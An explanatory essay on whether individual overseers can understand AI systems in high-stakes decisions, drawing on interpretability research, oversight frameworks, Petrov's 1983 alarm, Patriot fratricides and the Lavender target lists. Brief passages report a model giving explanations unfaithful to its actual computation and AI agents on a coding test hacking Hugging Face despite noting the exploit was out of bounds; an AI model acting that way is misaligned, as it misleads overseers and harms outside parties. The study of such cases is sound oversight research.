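# Whether individual humans can understand and oversee complex AI systems used in high-stakes decisions

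## What it takes to understand and oversee an AI system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving a person, the overseer, the power to accept, correct or stop an AI system's outputs. Armies use overseers for software that proposes targets, hospitals use them for software that reads scans, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk. Often the overseer also answers for the harm if the system is wrong and nobody stops it. Oversight assumes that the overseer understands the system well enough to catch its mistakes. Researchers disagree about how often this is true, partly because "understanding" can mean several things.

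In a hypothetical case, a duty officer is on the night shift at a military headquarters. A screen shows a building on a map, labeled "weapons store", with a recommendation to strike it and a confidence score of 90 percent. The officer has four minutes to press one of two buttons, approve or reject.

### What the software on the desk can do

The officer is using a decision support system, software that gathers, ranks or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews a sample of these systems built for military use, most of them American. Some show the current situation, for example by mapping friendly and enemy forces. Others help with planning, including choosing targets and matching weapons to them, and some attempt prediction, such as forecasting political unrest. Many products mix these tasks. The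 narrowest tools do a single task whose result can be checked, such as working out from an image which areas a sniper at a given point can see. The broadest are chat assistants, which vendors advertise for everything from reading intelligence to sending commands to a drone. Probasco and colleagues expect operators to use these assistants for tasks that nobody has tested them on.

How much to trust a tool depends heavily on its data. Weather forecasters have a huge number of measurements and understand the physics well, but their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. People forecasting uprisings have at most a few hundred past cases to work from, and people looking for an enemy's best weapons are looking for something the enemy is hiding. Even with more data, some uncertainty remains. A thousand tosses of a fair coin are enough to show that heads comes up about half the time, but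 they don't help anyone predict the next toss.

The wording of a score matters for the same reason. Probasco and colleagues contrast a screen that shows a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. In the second style, the duty officer's screen would read, "Of the buildings that scored like this in tests, nine in ten were weapons stores." An officer who reads that would naturally ask where the tests took place.

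How often the software's flags are right depends on how common weapons stores are where it is used. Suppose the developers tested it on a sample in which half the buildings were weapons stores, and it flagged 90 percent of the stores and 10 percent of the other buildings. Out of 100 buildings, it flagged 45 stores and 5 others, so 90 percent of its flags were right. The army then uses it in a town where only one building in twenty is a weapons store. Among 1,000 buildings there are 50 stores, of which the software flags 45, and 950 other buildings, of which it flags 95. Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or about one in three, but the screen still shows 90 percent.

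That example assumes the software recognises weapons stores as well in the new town as in the old one, which it often won't. Probasco and colleagues point out that a model trained to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may do badly on pictures of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits.

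### Three meanings of "understanding"

An officer who wants to understand the recommendation might be after any of the following:

- **The mechanism:** how the system works inside, meaning the computation that turns a picture into a label.
- **The failure pattern:** where, when and how often the system goes wrong.
- **The grounds for this output:** what led to the label on this building, which might be the trucks outside, the shape of the roof or a smudge on the lens.

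A person can have one of these without the others. An officer might know from experience that the software performs poorly in snow without knowing how it works, while an engineer who knows the design in detail might never have heard about the problem. Neither could necessarily explain why the software labeled this particular building as it did.

An explanation that the system writes under its score may not describe how it produced that score. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the computation inside Claude, the company's own language model, which is the type of text-generating system behind chatbots. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path produced a rough total while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly. But Claude's explanation of how it got 95 was the method children learn at school, in which they carry the 1. On a harder problem, where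 the researchers had supplied a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and produced steps that led to it.

If the officer's screen adds "flagged because of vehicle traffic", that explanation is another output of the system and may not match what produced the label. It could even do harm. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which unfaithful explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

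### Why a trained model is opaque

A programmer writing the weapons-store detector by hand would write rules, such as flagging a building if the vehicle count and door measurements are both high. Developers of a trained model instead set up a neural network, a very large web of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. They feed it labelled pictures, measure how far its answers are from the labels, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network labels pictures well. The developers choose the data, the shape of the network and the measure of error, but the network's rule comes from training and nobody writes it down. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in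 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that this alarm is justified.

A system is opaque to a person who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Ordinary software can be opaque in this sense because of its size. Hardly anyone will read a program of several million lines, and the person operating it has usually read none of them. But every line is an instruction in a language that programmers know, and most lines belong to named parts with specific purposes. When the program gives a strange answer, an engineer can find the part responsible and ignore the rest. Organisations can also divide a large program among engineers, so that ten of them examine ten times as much code as one could. Dividing a trained model among ten people would give each of them a tenth of the parameters, but no instructions to read.

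Researchers who study the insides of neural networks, a field known as interpretability, now disagree about whether that last point is still true. For years they regarded a network's single units, or neurons, as too tangled to interpret. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames much of the tangle in one early image model on design flaws and weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata adds that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but offers the general picture as a working hypothesis. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*,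 found that short descriptions fit neurons well and that researchers can predict when the neurons will fire.

The practical results so far are mixed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. If the work holds up, the ten people will be able to learn what each neuron responds to. They would still have to work out why a great many neurons together produced "weapons store".

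The large laboratories are also not mainly working towards complete understanding at present. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models' mechanisms and towards work that could help with safety within months. Part of the reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write catches less. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Smith and seven co-authors reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

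Time and access matter as much as the state of the science. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to make sense of the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the computation. The duty officer has four minutes and no access to the model's internals. Any advance in interpretability will reach the officer as a specialist's report, which the officer must decide whether to believe. Investigators can also run short of time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, working on a coding test, hacked the company Hugging Face. Investigators could read one agent's written reasoning, in which it acknowledged that the exploit was out of bounds. Yet there was so much evidence that outside investigators had to "heavily delegate" their analysis "to often-unreliable AI agents", according to Axios.

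Some AI experts argue in Fortune (2025) that the problem is not troubling, because human minds are often inscrutable too and people still depend on one another. This argument has considerable merit. A commander who acts on a scout's report knows nothing about the scout's neurons, and the scout may be mistaken about their own reasons. But the commander knows from long experience how people go wrong: they misjudge distances in the dark, get tired, and see what they fear. The argument therefore weakens the case for requiring people to understand an AI system's mechanism, but it makes knowing how the system tends to fail look more important, and experience with people does not provide that knowledge.

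### Approving and watching

With an approve button, the officer is a human in the loop, because the system cannot act until a person agrees. If the army instead lets the strike go ahead after four minutes unless the officer presses stop, the officer only monitors. A lapse in attention would then let the strike happen, whereas with the approve button it would only cause a delay.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, counts both arrangements as oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce risk sufficiently, in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene when necessary. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the overseer and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer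 needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and some available action has to work in the situation. Overseers are more likely to miss information after long stretches of passive watching, because people are bad at staying vigilant when nothing happens.

The framework also divides oversight into several layers. In its example, a hospital uses software to look for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist corrects the result for an individual patient. A clinical safety officer monitors results across many patients for drift, the slow loss of accuracy as conditions change. A compliance officer checks that the hospital follows the rules and can order the developers to retrain the model.

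The layers matter for the duty officer because a failure pattern rarely shows in a single case. If two thirds of the flags in the new town are wrong, only someone who reviews a few hundred of them will discover it. The officer, looking at one building, sees a figure of 90 percent. Unless somebody collects the results and sends them to the desk, even a diligent officer may never find out. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when a structure makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They add that overseeing each action as it happens may not be feasible at all in systems made of many interacting AI agents.

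### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes reducing risk as the goal and derives four requirements for an effective overseer.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that lack this power, such as a reject button that sends a message nobody reads. A button that works is a real option even if pressing it has significant drawbacks.

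Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what the risks are, and which action would reduce them. An overseer can be ignorant of a good deal and still know enough to do the job. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. They don't address how much knowledge is enough in a given setting, which is the most important question for the officer with the map.

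Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A reflex can count as self-control, as when someone hits the stop button an instant before a robot would strike a worker. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, can weaken both self-control and knowledge.

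The last requirement is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. An overseer may fail to meet it out of malice, but also because of ordinary workplace incentives. If the officer must write a report after every rejection but not after an approval, they may ignore a weak hunch about the building.

The list leaves out time because time acts through the other items. Sterz and colleagues observe that a few seconds may be too short to learn anything useful, and that an override available for only a split second may expire before anyone can use it. Four minutes is ample time to press a button and may be enough to phone a unit near the building, if there is one, but it is far too short to find out how the software performs in this town.

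### Control, knowledge and blame

Philosophers usually name control and knowledge as the two conditions a person must meet to deserve blame. On a standard reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, control means that the person could have done otherwise. In the list from Sterz and colleagues, causal power and self-control together supply control, and epistemic access supplies knowledge. Fitting intentions are required for effective oversight but not for blame. An officer who approves bad strikes out of spite, for example, is entirely to blame but is not an effective overseer. Sterz and colleagues therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

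Under the formula, an officer who knows too little to be an effective safeguard also knows too little to be fairly blamed, at least directly.

The qualification "directly" matters because ignorance does not always excuse people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a button on a gym wall, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he had thrown away the instruction booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. In those cases his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it excuses him only partly or not at all. The knowledge condition therefore covers what people should have known as well as what they knew.

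Philosophers disagree about how far back this goes. One group argues that John is to blame for discarding the booklet only if he realised at the time that he was doing wrong, or if his failure to realise it traces back to an earlier fault, and so on. Applied strictly, this argument excuses a great many people. Its opponents give the example of a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food without ever thinking of the danger. Most people would still blame the babysitter.

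Suppose the building was a bakery. If the training course covered the software's poor record in new towns and the officer skipped it, the officer is in John's position with the booklet. If nobody had ever tested the software in a town like this one, the officer had no equivalent of the booklet to read. The fault may then lie with whoever sent the system there untested, or it may be spread across so many people that it is difficult to blame any of them, which is called the problem of many hands. Some philosophers argue that no one may be at fault, which they call a responsibility gap.

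Views also differ on what the officer had to foresee. On a strict view, a person is responsible for a consequence only if they believed their act could lead to an event of just that kind. Others think a general belief that someone might get hurt is enough. An officer who knows that one flag in ten is wrong meets this looser standard on every shift, without knowing anything special about the bakery. Knowing the failure pattern is therefore enough for blame on the looser view, while the strict view requires a belief more specific to the case.

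Accountability does not seem to require the officer to understand the mechanism, just as it does not for the commander with the scout. It does seem to require knowing the failure pattern, because without it the score on the screen has no definite meaning. But an officer who knows only that nine flags in ten are right cannot tell which one is wrong. The officer could approve them all, which gives the same result as having no officer, or reject them all, which gives the same result as having no software. To do better, the officer needs either the true grounds for this output or separate evidence about the building, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who can see it. The remaining question is whether one person on shift can know the failure pattern, get evidence that the system did not supply, and weigh the two within the four minutes.

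## Petrov in 1983 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on shift in a bunker near Moscow where a computer searched satellite data for launches of American nuclear missiles. He had to judge whether the computer's warnings were real, a version of the duty officer's problem. Keating (2026) writes that Petrov is presumably the sort of person people have in mind when they ask for a human in the loop on nuclear weapons. Keating's article, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, was prompted by a false AI-assisted report that nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship.

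Twenty years after Petrov's alarm, during the invasion of Iraq, US crews operating the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft. Both the Patriot and the Soviet warning system followed rules written by people, and a patient engineer could have explained any of their outputs. They were hard to oversee for reasons other than the opacity of a trained model.

### The alarm

Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more launches, and the warning changed to "missile strike". Thirty years later, in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, Petrov recalled that he sat frozen for a few seconds. No rule limited how long he could think, but he knew that any delay would leave the Soviet leadership with less time.

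His main reason for doubt was the small size of the attack. Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that Petrov had learned in training to expect hundreds of missiles. Five made no sense to him as the start of a nuclear war.

He also doubted the equipment. The Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system only that year, hoping to extend its warning time from about 15 minutes with ground radars to perhaps 30, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. Petrov came to believe that the hardware had gone into service too early. The strength of the alert bothered him too, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all under those conditions. An officer who knew less about the system might have taken the clean result as evidence that the attack was real.

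Petrov told the BBC that a separate group of operators, using other sensors, had registered no missiles, although the protocol required him to decide from the computer's readouts. This was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. According to Physics Today, the ground radars would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later, so their screens would at first have been empty whether or not there was an attack.

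Petrov phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He was not certain of it, and in 2013 he said the odds had been 50-50. Twenty-three minutes after the call, nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right.

The most likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues think high clouds near a missile base in Montana reflected it into the satellite's infrared sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out natural light, but around the autumn equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up to produce such a reflection. RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out these reflections failed. Someone could have read every line of the software and still missed the problem unless they also knew how clouds over Montana behave in late September. Petrov did not know about this failure pattern either, only that the system was new enough to have undiscovered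 faults.

### How much depended on Petrov

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a procedure that casts doubt on the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. Soviet strategy was to absorb an attack and then retaliate. After an alarm, the General Staff would have called the political and military leaders together, and they could have issued a preliminary command. That command opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then the leaders could have chosen not to respond.

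Podvig told Korducki that alerts also went up the chain automatically, so Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Forden and colleagues suspect that an alert did go up automatically that night, since Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. Chatham House takes the more moderate view that his report calmed a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. This seems the safest reading, although the evidence is thin. Podvig warns that almost no documents on Soviet false alarms are available and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

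If Podvig is right about the procedure, Petrov's even odds look less alarming, because an organisation can tolerate a 50-50 judgement from one officer if several other people and a different set of sensors provide further checks before any launch.

Petrov's superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted to blame a person for what the hardware had done.

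### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The inquiry's findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

A Patriot battery's crew sit at a control station and see icons rather than aircraft. The icons show how the computer has classified what the radar has found. This crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the icon for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, appeared and moved straight towards them. The computer identified such missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them.

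The crew did check whether the Tornado was friendly. They sent a coded radio signal that military aircraft answer using equipment called IFF, for "identification friend or foe". They got no reply because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The crew could not try the second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had only a partial picture of the airspace. The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries could fire.

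The computer treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply from the broken IFF set looked to the crew like confirmation. In Petrov's case, by contrast, the missing radar contacts counted against the alarm.

The crew had about one minute according to the British inquiry, but less than ten seconds according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how the service had handled the human side of the system. In either case, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify it once its path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence.

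The inquiry found that the crew had complied with those rules. It listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules themselves, crew training and the Tornado's faulty IFF. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. His statement fairly describes the problem of many hands. A different decision by any of several groups might have saved the aircraft, and most of those people were far from the control station.

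### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference produced a track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at a threat unless someone intervenes. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in this mode or forgot it under pressure. A launcher fired, and in the last part of its flight the interceptor used its own radar to search for the nonexistent missile. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and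 the pilot was killed.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it found there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thought this was hindsight and that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas and probably destroyed every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Because friendly flights so outnumbered enemy missiles, an error rate of about one in 20,000 flights still meant that two of the eleven engagements by US Patriot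 units, or 18 percent, hit coalition aircraft.

The task force identified three shortfalls. IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also ran largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. This suited defence against a heavy missile attack, but in this war nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

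Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that this information never reached operator training. Some crews discovered the problem during the war. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery, saw operators trying to work out whether the targets on their screens were real, according to *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004). Some of the targets did not exist, and others were American aircraft that the system had labelled as incoming missiles.

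### Why automation leaves people the hard part

Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London had published an explanation for such failures in 1983, the year of Petrov's alarm. Her paper, *Ironies of Automation*, argues that automating a process can make problems worse for its human operators. It is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. Operators usually take over when something strange has happened, so they need more skill than usual. But people lose the fine timing of physical actions without practice, and they recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An experienced operator who has been watching an automatic plant may therefore have lost the necessary skills by the time it breaks down. Bainbridge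 mentions a concern that the automated plants of the day were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have the same skills.

Operators also need to know what is happening now. In manually controlled plants, some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm at once has to decide with very little information.

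Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is wrong.

Even an alert and skilled operator would face the last difficulty. Designers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. But if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge calls monitoring the computer under these conditions an impossible task.

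More training is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive, and simulations can't include faults that nobody has thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice at handling failures.

Much of this applies to the Patriot batteries. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army gave Patriot operators less training and used less experienced crews. A general later asked the Army's researchers how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The officer in the F/A-18 case had lost track of the system's current state, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

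The Tornado shootdown fits less well, because the Patriot crew were paying attention. They noticed the track, checked for IFF and followed the rules. They also hadn't lost the skill of recognising false alarms, because the Army had never properly taught it to them. The Army's investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". A crew with the same training and perfect concentration would probably have fired too.

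Petrov's case fits the theory less well, since he seems to have managed the impossible task. He could not trace the computer's reasoning, so he used the one method that Bainbridge leaves open and asked whether the conclusion was believable. He could judge this because his knowledge of nuclear war came from outside the computer and did not depend on practice at the console. Still, one correct decision by a man who gave himself even odds of being right is not much evidence that other officers could do the same.

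### What Petrov had and the Patriot crews lacked

Petrov's most useful advantage was an idea of what a real attack would look like. The Patriot crews had trained on generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with the Iraqi air force grounded there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a missile on their screen, so they also needed to know that a friendly aircraft coming in to land with a broken IFF set could look exactly like one. They could have learned this from a short warning, without understanding how the software worked.

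Petrov could also consult people watching with other instruments, whereas the Tornado crew had a weak radio link and an IFF check that failed without any indication. He had reason to distrust his new system, while Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had encouraged its users to trust it.

The risks of rejecting the system's warning also differed. If the icon had been a real anti-radiation missile, a crew that held fire could have died within the minute. Petrov believed nobody would be able to correct him if he was wrong, but according to Podvig, the Soviet system did not depend on his being right. Petrov showed courage and good sense, but it would be unfair to attribute the contrast to those qualities. He thought his civilian education had helped. He was the only officer on his team who had one, and he believed any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm.

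An army can deliberately give its crews some of these advantages. After 2003, the US Army added cases like the wartime incidents to Patriot training and tried out a new command centre to give crews a fuller picture of the sky. But when it tested the changes in 2006, crews still shot down friendly aircraft in the exercises, and Hawley found in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when a test departed from its script.

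Giving operators enough time is harder. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to ask for permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Bainbridge saw no role for human judgement in plant failures that unfold in seconds. She argued that the response must be automatic and reliable, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Not building the system would not solve the problem in air defence, because people also die if nothing stops the missiles.

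## The Lavender target lists in Gaza

The Patriot crews had to decide in seconds because a missile seemed to be coming at them. In late 2023, an Israeli intelligence officer who faced no such threat spent about 20 seconds on each person proposed for an air strike in Gaza. The names came from Lavender, a computer tool that the Israeli military used in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. Almost everything the public knows about Lavender comes from anonymous officers or from the military, which rejects much of what the officers say.

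### What the officers described

The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the tool in *'Lavender'* (2024), published in the Israeli magazine +972. He had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. Before the war, in a 2021 book, a writer using the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." had proposed a machine that could produce thousands of targets in the heat of battle, and complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. Abraham identified the writer as the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit.

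Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely they resembled known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Fortune (2024) noted that its training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, who do rescue work. A system trained on that data could learn to treat a rescue worker's habits as signs of a fighter.

Someone has to choose the score above which a person is listed as a target, and a lower cut-off yields more names and more mistakes. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later podcast, Abraham called the army's threshold arbitrary. At its longest, the list included as many as 37,000 Palestinians marked as suspected militants, though officers may have approved strikes on far fewer.

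During the first weeks of the war, according to Abraham's sources, officers could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence. One said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to make sure he was male. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that it sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group, or none. The error rate reportedly came from a check on a sample of the list, after which the army approved its wide use.

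A second program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted the army when one of them entered his home. The army bombed them there, usually at night with their families present, because the men were easier to find at home.

Some of these claims have stronger evidence than others. Abraham said in the podcast that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim and often finds four or five. The 20-second figure, however, comes from one officer describing their own habit. Some of his sources felt guilty about what they had done, while others saw nothing wrong with it and were happy to talk. Those who saw nothing wrong had no obvious reason to make the process look worse than it was.

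### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded in a statement to The Guardian, which had published the same testimony. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

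A longer account by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, describes the steps before a strike. An intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. Each strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. A person cannot be treated as a target solely because they are in the Lavender database. The IDF says that such tools give analysts better information and reduce errors.

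Much of this reply is about rules, but the officers described what happened in practice. Officers can glance at a name for 20 seconds even when the army requires an independent examination. The IDF also calls it "completely false" that Lavender selects targets autonomously, but Abraham's main charge was that people approved its selections with hardly any checking.

The officers' account and the IDF's still conflict on two points. The officers said that the army had given sweeping permission to skip the examination, which is hard to reconcile with a binding rule that requires one. They also described a machine that estimates who is a militant, which the IDF says it does not use. This second disagreement may be partly about wording, since software that cross-references sources could also rank people by the result. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes Lavender as a decision support system that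 ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis published by the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the tools seemed to have served speed more than accuracy, but that nobody could fully assess the claims without access to the systems. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) likewise found the reporting limited and hard to verify.

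### What has come out since 2024

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. The Washington Post then found that senior Israeli officers had argued over whether such tools' recommendations were getting enough scrutiny, as The Jerusalem Post reported. This evidence is useful because it came from a different newsroom. The military told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate, according to the NZ Herald's version of the article.

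Abraham has since added that the check on the target's sex was the only supervision for many months, and that officers could not know how the system reached its scores. He also says that the army allowed strikes on a single low-ranking suspect that were expected to kill up to 20 civilians. The IDF maintains that it never sets such numbers by category.

In September 2026 Abraham and the cinematographer Rachel Szor presented a documentary at the Venice film festival with testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Its title, *NAZA*, is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. On 13 October the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, demanded a criminal investigation of the sources. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic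 Slaughter* (2026), an article on an activist site, quotes him as calling the film "defamatory" and accusing those involved of "exposing highly classified information". The second accusation suggests he believes at least some of the sources had real access, but it does not confirm what they said about Lavender.

Twenty-four witnesses are stronger evidence than six, but Abraham gathered both sets of testimony, and because the witnesses are anonymous, it is hard to tell whether any of them are in both groups. The army's approval records would be much better evidence of how long officers spent on each name.

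### What a 20-second check can catch

If officers had approved all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, the work would have taken about 206 hours. Twenty people working ten-hour days could have finished in just over a day. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. These figures are illustrative, because the real number of approvals is unknown and the error rate may have changed whenever the army moved the cut-off.

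The army assumed that the fighters it was looking for were men, so it treated any woman on the list as a mistake. Checking that a target was male could catch only mistakes of that kind. Suppose that 5 percent of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women. The officers would have removed 185 names and left 3,515 men on the list by mistake, so the error rate would have fallen from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent.

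Even if half of the people listed by mistake had been women, 1,850 men would have wrongly stayed on the list. A system that selects people for their resemblance to male fighters probably misidentifies mostly men, so the lower figure for women seems more realistic. The check would not catch a male rescue worker wrongly flagged as a fighter, however carefully the officer carried it out.

Unlike the Patriot crews, the officers using Lavender therefore knew something about how their system tended to fail. But like the duty officer who knows only that nine flags in ten are right, they could not tell which names were wrong without separate evidence, such as the raw intelligence, which they reportedly were not required to read.

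### The responsibility vacuum

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, offer a formal description of approvals that have lost their connection to understanding. Their subject is software companies, where AI agents write changes to a program, automatic tests check them, and an engineer signs off. They define a responsibility vacuum for a decision D as follows, where E stands for any person or other entity:

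Vacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

The decision took effect, and nobody had both authority over it and the capacity to understand it. Authority is the formal right to trigger the decision, and a person can have it without understanding the decision. Capacity is the ability to reconstruct, in the time available, what went into the decision, how the system processed it and how it could be wrong. Even an expert lacks capacity if they have too little time, attention or access to the original evidence.

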